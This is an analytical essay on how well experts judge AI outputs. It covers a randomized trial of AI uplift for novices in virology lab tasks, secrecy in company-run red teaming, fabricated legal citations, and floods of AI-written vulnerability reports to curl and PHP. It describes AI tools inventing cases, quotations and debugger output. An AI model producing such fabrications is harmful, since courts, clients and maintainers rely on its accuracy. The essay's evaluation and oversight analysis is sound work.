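A flawed model may help a trained biologist more than it helps a novice, because the biologist can often tell when a step has failed and try again. This makes it hard for experts to judge how much the model would help other people. Experts ask precise questions and correct small mistakes as they go, so they may not notice how much of the work they have done themselves.

False alarms matter here too, because companies build safeguards around these judgements. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would sometimes react to harmless requests. A biology question could make the system switch to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update, intended to interfere less with ordinary questions about health and education, cut these switches by about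 85% in the company's tests. To know whether the update made the safeguards better or only more lenient, one would also need to know how many dangerous requests they caught before and after it.

### Comparing expert opinion with a laboratory trial

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI, withhold it from others, and compare what each group can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

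Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups, so the trial measured the effect of access to AI, not training. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

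The five tasks were based on skills used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four people with AI and five people without it completed all three, a difference that was not significant. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed much higher completion rates when they decided how many people to recruit. A separate panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had also made forecasts before the trial.

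| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel's forecast for the people without AI was reasonably good. That group had only 76 people, so a result of 6.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, which includes the forecast of 12%. But the corresponding range for the group with AI is about 1% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. Four people in that group succeeded, while the panel expected about 21.

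The trial fairly clearly rules out the panel's forecast that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25. That remains possible, because so few people finished that the trial's confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Some results also suggested that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using an analysis they devised after seeing the results, they estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

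Experts had misjudged both the AI and the tasks. The protocols were considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but it was easier than they had thought.

The participants' behaviour suggests why good answers didn't lead to finished work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices couldn't recognise the errors. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual tasks are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the weeks, belief that AI was useful for the work fell among people who had it and rose among those who didn't.

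An expert's opinion that a model would help a novice is therefore weak evidence of how much it would help. Experts can judge which information is accurate and which obstacles matter, and Anthropic used them for that, but estimating the size of the effect requires a comparison group. One mistaken forecast doesn't show that experts always overestimate uplift. It was also a combined forecast, so the subject experts alone may have done better or worse.

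The trial is also out of date as a measure of AI because it used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Anthropic says its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, pose a "substantial risk of uplift" because of their abilities in cybersecurity and biology research. A company that wants to measure this risk will have to repeat the experiment, preferably with enough people to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which this trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting.

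### The market for expert graders

Misuse testing is a small specialty compared with the business of recruiting professionals to teach and grade AI. Mercor, founded in 2023, is one of the largest recruiters. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that it recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) says Mercor has about 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and cooks. Some write the rubrics that AI developers use to train and grade models.

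Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys, while an advertisement for copywriting work promised $45 an hour or more. The second figure comes from 科技迷M's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of an American magazine feature. It tells the story of Katya, a pseudonym for a former journalist who had lost content marketing work to AI. The advertisement led her to a Mercor page, which she closed because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still out of work, she received an invitation to apply to Mercor and did.

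An AI called Melvin interviewed Katya by video and asked specific questions about her CV. Mercor then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Nobody told her which company the work was for. The project had been running for some time, but it stopped suddenly two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. Mercor next offered her work grading chatbot conversations. The introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, on a Sunday evening.

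These checks may establish who a candidate is and whether they can talk sensibly about their work, but they don't measure how often the candidate catches real problems or raises false alarms. A grader who gets only two days on a project also can't get the long practice with clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expert judgement.

Recruiters also look for people with public reputations. In November 2026 the science journalist John Horgan received an email that praised his books and column and invited him to join Mercor's network of generalists, whose work includes grading AI answers. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, Horgan (2026) wondered whether to accept. His reputation as a writer doesn't show how good he would be at finding a model's errors.

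High pay for work done at home also attracts fraud. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. The companies forbid such sales, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter posed as a Spaniard in a messaging group that traded accounts for Outlier, an AI training platform. A man with a Kenyan phone number soon contacted him, looking for someone in Spain to open an account for the man to use. Outlier and its competitors link accounts to identity papers, addresses and tax numbers, but a verified person can still give the account to someone else.

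A recruiter's own staff can commit fraud too. Forbes reported that Mercor had fired a manager on its Anthropic account. According to several former employees, the manager had enrolled his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. A former employee told Gazetteer SF that the manager often paid contractors through the payment app Venmo and recorded the money as special bonuses, and that early staff knew and joked about it. The manager declined to comment.

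None of these reports measures how many graders are impostors or how much bad data they produce. Ordinary quality statistics could easily miss impostors, because a grader who approves everything will look accurate whenever errors are rare. Planting errors in the material to be graded would soon reveal such a grader.

### Secrecy and selection by the company under test

Some secrecy in red teaming is justified. Publishing a working jailbreak, or a detailed account of what a model revealed about a dangerous subject, could help the people the test is meant to stop. Unreleased models are also valuable trade secrets.

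The confidentiality agreements go further than this requires. Those for OpenAI's first bounty and its GPT-5.5 bounty covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If a participant thought OpenAI had underrated a serious finding, the agreement would apparently prevent them from saying so publicly. OpenAI allowed members of its network to publish their own research, but warned that red teaming work might stay confidential indefinitely. The company has published many findings in system cards, which it writes itself.

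The company whose model is being tested also chooses the risks to examine, the experts, the model version and the instructions. Ahmad and colleagues argue that internal teams should usually set the first priorities because they know the model best, and that outsiders can then broaden the search. This is sensible if the aim is to find faults that the company wants to fix. But the paper also claims that outside experts make the assessment more independent by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. They can do this only to a limited extent if the company selects them, pays them and requires their silence.

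Experts may have other reasons to stay on good terms with the company. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers often have research or business interests, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage. An expert who values that access might hesitate to write a harsh report. There is no evidence here that OpenAI or Anthropic dropped experts for being critical, but outsiders would have no way to find out if either had.

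Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that a study can keep hazardous details private without hiding its results. The researchers registered their plan in advance, had an independent statistician assign the groups, and published an outcome far from what the experts had forecast. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts weighed the risks of publishing before approving it. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on that board, so the trial was not wholly independent of the industry. However, the funders had no authority over the design.

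Companies could similarly publish how many experts took part in red teaming, how long they worked, which version they tested, and what risk ratings they gave before company review, without releasing any prompts. They could also let each expert add a short public statement, checked only for hazardous information, on whether the system card describes the findings fairly.

Someone other than the company would still need to choose the experts. Anthropic itself called in 2023 for impartial third parties to run national security evaluations, and by late 2026 both companies had let some outside evaluators work in-house. Ahmad and colleagues also want outsiders to set the thresholds for acceptable risk, so that a company can't set them after seeing the results.

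## Law: fabricated citations that lawyers and judges let through

A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists in about a minute, because courts publish their decisions, whereas red teamers have no reference answers for judging whether a biology answer is dangerous. Lawyers and judges have still let through a large number of cases that AI made up.

The first case of fabricated citations to become famous was *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York. The plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had invented, and Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two of the lawyers. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a later federal appeals court ruling, describes one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Its volume and page number led to a different case, and a real judge's name appeared among those who had supposedly decided *Varghese*.

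The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the story would spread widely and deter many professionals from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive.

### What the count of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). On 10 October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases then listed were American (Vaquill 2026), partly because American court records are easier to search. A British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee had 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month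 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some judges' own decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that an opposing lawyer noticed but the court didn't discuss.

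The database lists only the hallucinations that were caught, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares an earlier count of about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 lawsuits. If courts catch one in ten, the true figure is one in 4,100. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the real number is almost certainly higher than the documented one.

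The entries seem fairly reliable. Stanford CIS (2025) checked 117 American entries about lawyers and their staff and found that two actually involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, given how few cases he has found. He also offers a reference checker with paid plans (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), so he would have a commercial interest in concluding the opposite.

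The number of cases appears to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. The decline is probably smaller than it looks, though, because he finds many decisions late, and the totals for recent quarters will probably keep rising. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, which suggests that at least 33 of the additions were older.

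### Two rulings by federal judges

In July 2025 lawyers found serious errors in rulings by two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi. Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was responsible. In letters that October, the judges explained what had happened.

In the New Jersey case, shareholders accused CorMedix, a drug company, of lying about one of its products. On 30 June Neals refused to dismiss the lawsuit. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes the errors that a lawyer for CorMedix reported. Neals's opinion cited three earlier decisions to support the shareholders, but the courts in all three had dismissed shareholders' claims. The opinion also contained quotations that weren't in the cited decisions, and two that it wrongly attributed to the defendants.

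Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, found that the order named a library association and a sorority as plaintiffs, though neither had ever been part of the lawsuit, and quoted words that weren't in the law. According to the defendants' motion, which Law & Crime quotes, the order also relied on testimony from four people whose declarations weren't in the record.

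The people who used the AI had the first chance to catch these errors. Neals (2025) blames a law school intern who did legal research with ChatGPT without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information about the case. Neither judge explains why these users didn't check the results. In New Jersey, both the judge and the law school had forbidden the intern to use AI, which gave the intern a reason not to ask a colleague to check the work.

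Both judges write that other staff normally review drafts at several levels, including with citation-checking software, but that in these cases an early draft went onto the docket (the court's official record) without that review. Because the reviewers never saw the drafts, the two cases provide no evidence about how good such reviewers are at catching AI errors. The judges' letters share several sentences almost word for word, so they aren't fully independent accounts, and neither judge explains who filed the draft or how it got past the normal process.

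The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings, and neither mentions in his letter whether he had read the draft. Former judge Scheindlin told the ABA Journal, for its article *Who or what is to blame*, that most judges discuss each issue with a clerk, who then writes a first draft. Scheindlin described reviewing those drafts very carefully. A judge who reviewed the Mississippi order that carefully would probably have noticed plaintiffs who weren't in the case.

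The losing side caught the errors. Mississippi's lawyers asked for a correction within two days, and CorMedix's lawyer wrote to Neals after three weeks. Losing lawyers make good auditors because they know the case and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Lawyers in other cases had less reason to look. Some cited Neals's opinion in a lawsuit against another company and agreed to withdraw the citation only after their opponents pointed out the errors.

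Neals withdrew his opinion the day after he received the letter. Wingate replaced his order, but the corrected version still cited a 1974 appeals court decision that Vance and Bose couldn't find. On 1 August, Wingate called the mistakes clerical errors and refused to explain further, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. He gave a fuller account only after Grassley's inquiry.

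Both judges then changed their procedures. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. His staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. Neals, who had only told staff about his ban on AI, put it in writing and strengthened his review system.

Wingate's printouts are a good idea because they show that a case exists and make it easy for him to read what the court decided. Reading the decisions would have exposed the three reversed outcomes in New Jersey, but not most of the errors in his own order, such as the wrong plaintiffs and the missing declarations, because those concerned the lawsuit itself. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file to catch these.

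Neals's written ban seems less useful, since the intern had already ignored two bans. A ban may also encourage staff to hide their use of AI, and a reviewer who doesn't know AI helped write a draft probably won't be suspicious enough of it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some judges and law professors would rather courts embraced the technology.

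In both courts, a draft skipped review, and adding more review doesn't help if that can still happen. The filing software could block an opinion until a named reviewer had approved that exact version. Neither judge mentions a safeguard like this.

Judges can also miss errors introduced by the parties. In Georgia, an appeals court vacated an order in which a judge had sided with someone who apparently relied on fake AI citations. The vacated order is seemingly the first known ruling of its kind, according to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025).

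### Five checks on a citation

A lawyer auditing an AI's legal argument checks five things about the authorities it cites, each usually harder to check than the one before.

| Check | How to settle it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Search a database for the citation and compare the names | The database may lack a real case |
| Is the quotation in it? | Search the text of the decision | The words may come from a dissent, or from an argument the court rejected |
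| Does it support the proposition? | Read the decision | The case may concern the right subject but decide a different point |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a tool that tracks how later courts treated a case, then read the later decisions | The later court may have overturned only a part that doesn't matter here |
| What contrary authority is missing? | Research the question afresh | No search can prove that nothing is missing |

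Software can do nearly all of the first check. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, has a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags any it can't find. Someone still has to compare the case names, because a made-up case can carry a real case's number, as *Varghese* did. A flag doesn't prove the case is fake, since no collection is complete.

Software can also do most of the second check and the first part of the fourth. Commercial citators have tracked overturned cases for decades, but they require paid subscriptions. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, says the project is building a free citator and testing it on examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped compile.

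The third and fifth checks need legal judgement. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a citator search, and that a quick skim may confirm only that the case is from a related area of law. The citations that misled physicians in the dermatology trial were similar.

For the fifth check, the auditor has to think of arguments the AI left out. Suppose an AI cites four real decisions holding that a company needn't pay for a certain kind of loss, all quoted correctly and still good law. If a higher court has since decided otherwise in a case that doesn't mention any of the four, each citation may look sound on its own. A lawyer who knows the field might remember the newer decision, while one who doesn't would have to research the legal question from scratch.

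The *Fletcher* ruling concerned a reply brief in a dispute over an identity theft claim. The court listed 21 errors in the brief and concluded that the lawyer had used AI to write much or all of it without checking the result.

The first check would have found none of the 21 errors, because the cases were real. The second would have found 16, all invented quotations, 15 of them attributed to court decisions and one to the opponent's brief. Four of the remaining five misstated what a case had decided, and catching them would have required reading the decisions. For example, the brief claimed that an appeals court had reversed a sanction when the court had affirmed it. The last error was a claim that the opponent had never served a particular motion, and checking it required the record of the lawsuit.

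Elrod writes that hallucinations are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. If this shift continues, a lawyer who has learned only to look up citations will catch a shrinking share of the errors. Checking what a decision says also takes much longer than checking that it exists. If reading a decision properly takes 20 minutes, a brief that cites 30 decisions needs ten hours of reading, while software can look up all 30 citations almost at once.

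A lawyer who finds one error should recheck the whole document, because errors from the same careless use of AI tend to occur together. Several lawyers have instead fixed only what the court complained about. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes one who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, which is the problem the third check exposes. Masnick writes in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

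### How often legal AI tools make the harder errors

Makers of legal research tools try to prevent hallucinations by having a language model answer from real documents that the tool retrieves. Magesh and colleagues tested this approach in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* by putting more than 200 legal questions to tools made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the study covered the third check as well as the first.

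UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer at the lower rate and a 98% chance at the higher one. The tools used models that are now old, so current versions probably do better. The study tested the tools alone, so it doesn't show how many errors a lawyer would have caught.

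A 2026 test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, came closer to the fourth and fifth checks. Harvey had models write briefs, using real decisions and federal court records from the Free Law Project's collections. In part of the test, the models could search for case law themselves. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points their client didn't need to give up, and dropped strong arguments that had appeared in earlier filings.

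To spot a needless concession, an auditor has to know what the client wants and what the other side could have proved. Checking citations won't reveal it, because the brief may contain no false statements. Hicks gives no rates for these errors, so it isn't clear how common they are.

Courts have started testing similar tools for judges. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes trials in Los Angeles and Riverside counties of a system from the company Learned Hand, which writes research memos and can draft orders. The company says it tests the system for accuracy, but it had published no results by May 2026. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said the court was testing the system on motions that judges had already decided. The court can therefore compare the system's output with the judges' decisions, although those decisions may also be wrong.

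One Los Angeles judge worried that courts would use the AI's first analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it, which is a form of automation bias. The court could test for this at little expense by giving some judges an old motion with an AI memo containing planted errors, giving others the same motion with a sound memo or no memo, and comparing their rulings.

### Whether sanctions and courses reduce errors

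Courts have mostly responded to fabricated citations by punishing lawyers. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer had to pay $2,500, and the court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been honest about using AI. In 2025, a Los Angeles lawyer received what CalMatters calls a historic fine of $10,000 for citing cases that don't exist. By contrast, law professors thought neither Judge Neals nor Judge Wingate was likely to face discipline, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*.

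Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. Paying them seems sensible, since opposing lawyers are often the only ones who check, and their clients would otherwise bear the cost.

Lawyers can also be found at fault for citations they had little chance to check. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with fake citations. One of them, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, a problem that better training in checking citations wouldn't have solved. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but not on him, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

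There is good reason to doubt that warnings and courses are enough. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse despite news stories, presentations at lawyers' continuing education courses, scholarly articles and pleas from judges. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had already been sanctioned, without a fine, for recklessness in another case. In June 2025 she swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce professional standards, including discussions about diligence and candour. About three months later, she filed the brief with the 21 errors.

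Brinsa notes that the lawyer who merely removed the quotation marks led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a policy on using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the firm was not sanctioned. His case shows that a lawyer can fail at the third check even at a firm with a training programme. The programme may still have helped, because nobody knows how many errors the other employees caught.

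The database can't answer the question either. Cases multiplied in 2025 while courts were imposing sanctions, but lawyers' use of AI was also growing, and there might have been even more errors without the sanctions. Charlotin attributes the apparent fall in 2026 to better models, which is plausible, but lawyers may also have become more careful. Neither he nor Elrod compares lawyers who took a course with similar lawyers who didn't, or sanctioned lawyers with unsanctioned ones, so the effects of courses and sanctions remain unknown from their evidence.

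A state bar that is about to make an AI course compulsory could test whether the course reduces fabricated citations. It could randomly assign half of its lawyers to take the course in the first year and the rest in the second, then use software to look up every citation in the briefs both groups file during the first year. If one brief in 1,000 normally cites a fake case, the bar would need about 47,000 briefs from each group to have a good chance of detecting a course that halves the rate. That is a lot, but the briefs are mostly public and the lookup is automatic, so people would only have to examine the citations the software couldn't find.

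This design would count only fake cases, which a lawyer can avoid by running the same software before filing. To test whether a course teaches lawyers to notice when a real case doesn't support the argument, the bar would have to pay other lawyers to read a sample of the cited decisions without telling them who had taken the course.

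## Cybersecurity: judging vulnerability reports written by AI

Security researchers can often confirm an AI's claim by running the program, much as lawyers can look up a case. A vulnerability report describes a flaw that an attacker could use. Besides checking that the flaw is real, the person who receives the report must decide whether an attacker can reach the flaw, how severe it is, and whether the proposed fix works.

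AI has made vulnerability reports easy to write. Much of the work of judging them falls on the small groups that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

### One report, step by step

Suppose an AI examines a program that displays images. It reports that an image with a false width makes the program write data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The AI rates the bug "critical" and includes a test image and a proposed patch.

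The recipient first checks that the code exists, then opens the test image in a standard version of the program. A sanitizer, a tool that detects misuse of memory, can show where the error occurs. If nothing goes wrong, the report may be false, or the recipient may be using a different version or operating system from the reporter. Daubois helps judge reports about PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) therefore asks reporters for their version, their operating system and the smallest script that triggers the problem.

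Next, the recipient works out who could supply such an image. An attacker can't use the flaw if the program opens only pictures made by its own developers, but anyone can if a website runs the program on every picture visitors upload. PHP's team has a written policy on what doesn't count as a vulnerability. Among other things, it excludes malicious code that is valid PHP, since someone who can already run their own code on a server doesn't need a flaw to do so.

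According to Daubois, a vulnerability's severity depends on its impact, meaning what the attacker gains, but impact is what reporters most often gloss over. A crash may be only a nuisance if the program restarts at once, but an attacker who can make the program run their own code may be able to take over the server.

Finally, suppose the patch rejects any image above a certain width, and the test image no longer causes an error. The recipient still has to check whether a false height would cause the same error and whether the patch also rejects genuine panoramas. Reproducing the error might take ten minutes, while these checks might take several days.

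### How curl went from invented flaws to too many real ones

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. His 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examine an AI-written report from the worst period. The report named a function that didn't exist, described a crash that didn't happen, and included made-up output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program.

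At the time, curl had a bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. This worked when finding a flaw took a lot of skilled labour. Once people could use AI to write reports with almost no effort, they could send many in the hope that one would earn a bounty, and the maintainers had to check them all.

Stenberg tried requiring people reporting vulnerabilities to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to the technology news site LWN. People he banned could create new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that curl received seven submissions within 16 hours in January 2026. The project ended its bug bounty at the end of that month.

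Some of the AI-assisted reports were good even then. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish news site as saying that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections.

The reports then improved a lot. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg says the "high quality chaos" began around March. By October he found AI-assisted reports typically accurate, though much too wordy (*ignore the slop*, 2026). Ending the bounty may have helped by removing the reward for careless reports. But AI models were also improving, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much of the change came from ending the bounty.

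Better reports didn't reduce curl's workload. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that good ones take longer than bad ones. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), he reports that curl received about ten a day for several days in October. At four hours each, assessing them would take five people working full time. Stenberg spent most of that week sorting reports.

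Many of the reports describe a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context. Other reports are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

On 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerability reports in public, so that outsiders could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers could quickly place over 90% of submissions from the last few years below high severity. The new policy seems sensible for an overloaded team, but if someone rates a serious flaw as medium, attackers can read about it before there is a fix.

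Even mostly accurate reports may not be worth the time they take. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, one of medium severity and 44 low. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the findings came with test cases, and many with proposed patches. Forty-one pointed to real problems, but Stenberg called their severity trivial and thought curl might reconsider taking part if this continued.

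Stenberg is much more enthusiastic about Aisle, a security company whose AI tools and staff have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the skilled people behind the tools and their detailed, accurate findings. Aisle's employees have also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. When the sender employs experts to check the findings and help with repairs, the recipient has less to do. Stenberg doesn't compare Aisle's tools with and without those experts, though, so we don't know how much the experts contribute.

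### Outside experts' checks of Claude Mythos

Anthropic has used Claude Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and other Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings, decide whether they are real, rate their severity, and write reports for the maintainers.

By 2 November 2026 the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, according to a dashboard published by Anthropic (2026). This is strong evidence that AI can find real flaws in large numbers. But Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, so the rate may differ for unreviewed findings. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

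What counts as a valid finding, and who decides, differs a lot between projects:

| Findings or reports | Who judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6,376 findings by Claude models in many projects | Security firms engaged by Anthropic | 94.2% real, including duplicates |
| 5 findings from the first Mythos scan of curl | curl's maintainers | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false |
| 45 findings from Anthropic's scanning service | curl's maintainers | 41 real problems, not necessarily vulnerabilities |
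| Reports to PHP, July to mid-October 2026 | PHP's security team | 15 vulnerabilities published, 106 reports closed |

The first Mythos scan of curl did much worse than the dashboard's average. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, stressed that the scan found a "singular" vulnerability, and ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Mythos Identifies Low-Severity Vulnerability in cURL* gives the verdicts on the other four findings. If each finding had only a 5.8% chance of being false, the chance of three or more false findings out of five would be less than 1 in 500, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the result. Experts had already searched curl's code thoroughly, and false alarms make up a larger share of findings when real flaws are rarer.

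The dashboard shows severity ratings from Claude, the security firms and the maintainers, but no overall rate of agreement. In its newest entries, Claude and the firm both rated nine disclosed findings "high", but nine findings from a single day are too few to show much. Anthropic describes the firms as re-assessing severity, which suggests they may see Claude's rating first. If so, some of the agreement could come from automation bias. Asking the firms to rate some findings without seeing Claude's rating would test this.

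Experts can't review vulnerabilities as fast as AI models report them. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by 22 May. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966, but the number waiting had risen from about 21,000 to nearly 32,000. The firms reviewed about 27 a day between those dates, and at that pace they would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing new.

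Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without this check, leaving them to do the checking themselves. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic warns that the findings sent directly may include false positives. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 findings they had received by either route. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, but a slow one.

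### The PHP flaw that experts took for a crash

In October 2026 PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a server. Experts had nearly discovered this danger two years earlier.

In 2024 five people from the security firm Quarkslab spent 57 days auditing the core of PHP. One of them, Mihail Kirov, describes the work in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. The auditors found a reliable way to crash PHP and suspected the flaw might have worse consequences. But they investigated how easily an attacker could use it to take a website offline, and reported it as a denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable.

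The auditors had tested PHP on a common type of server that shuts down the affected process when this crash occurs. On another common type, the process keeps running with damaged memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Reproducing the flaw had shown that it was real but made it look less dangerous than it was. Kirov writes that further tests on the first type of server would only have made the auditors more confident in the wrong verdict.

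Kirov thinks the auditors lacked an attack developer's reflex to ask what a crash leaves behind. A course could train this reflex using old flaws whose severity experts first underestimated. Trainees would reproduce each flaw, rate it, and then learn what attackers could do with it. This lesson is plausible but untested, and Kirov is writing with hindsight while working for a company that sells AI security tools.

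While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed signs of the deeper problem. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team suspected that an attack was possible but knew of no way to carry one out. The team worked on several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing software or creating a new way to knock sites offline, and the team, which decides by consensus, found it hard to choose. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action in 2024. That is a little harsh, since the team did work on fixes, but it released none of them.

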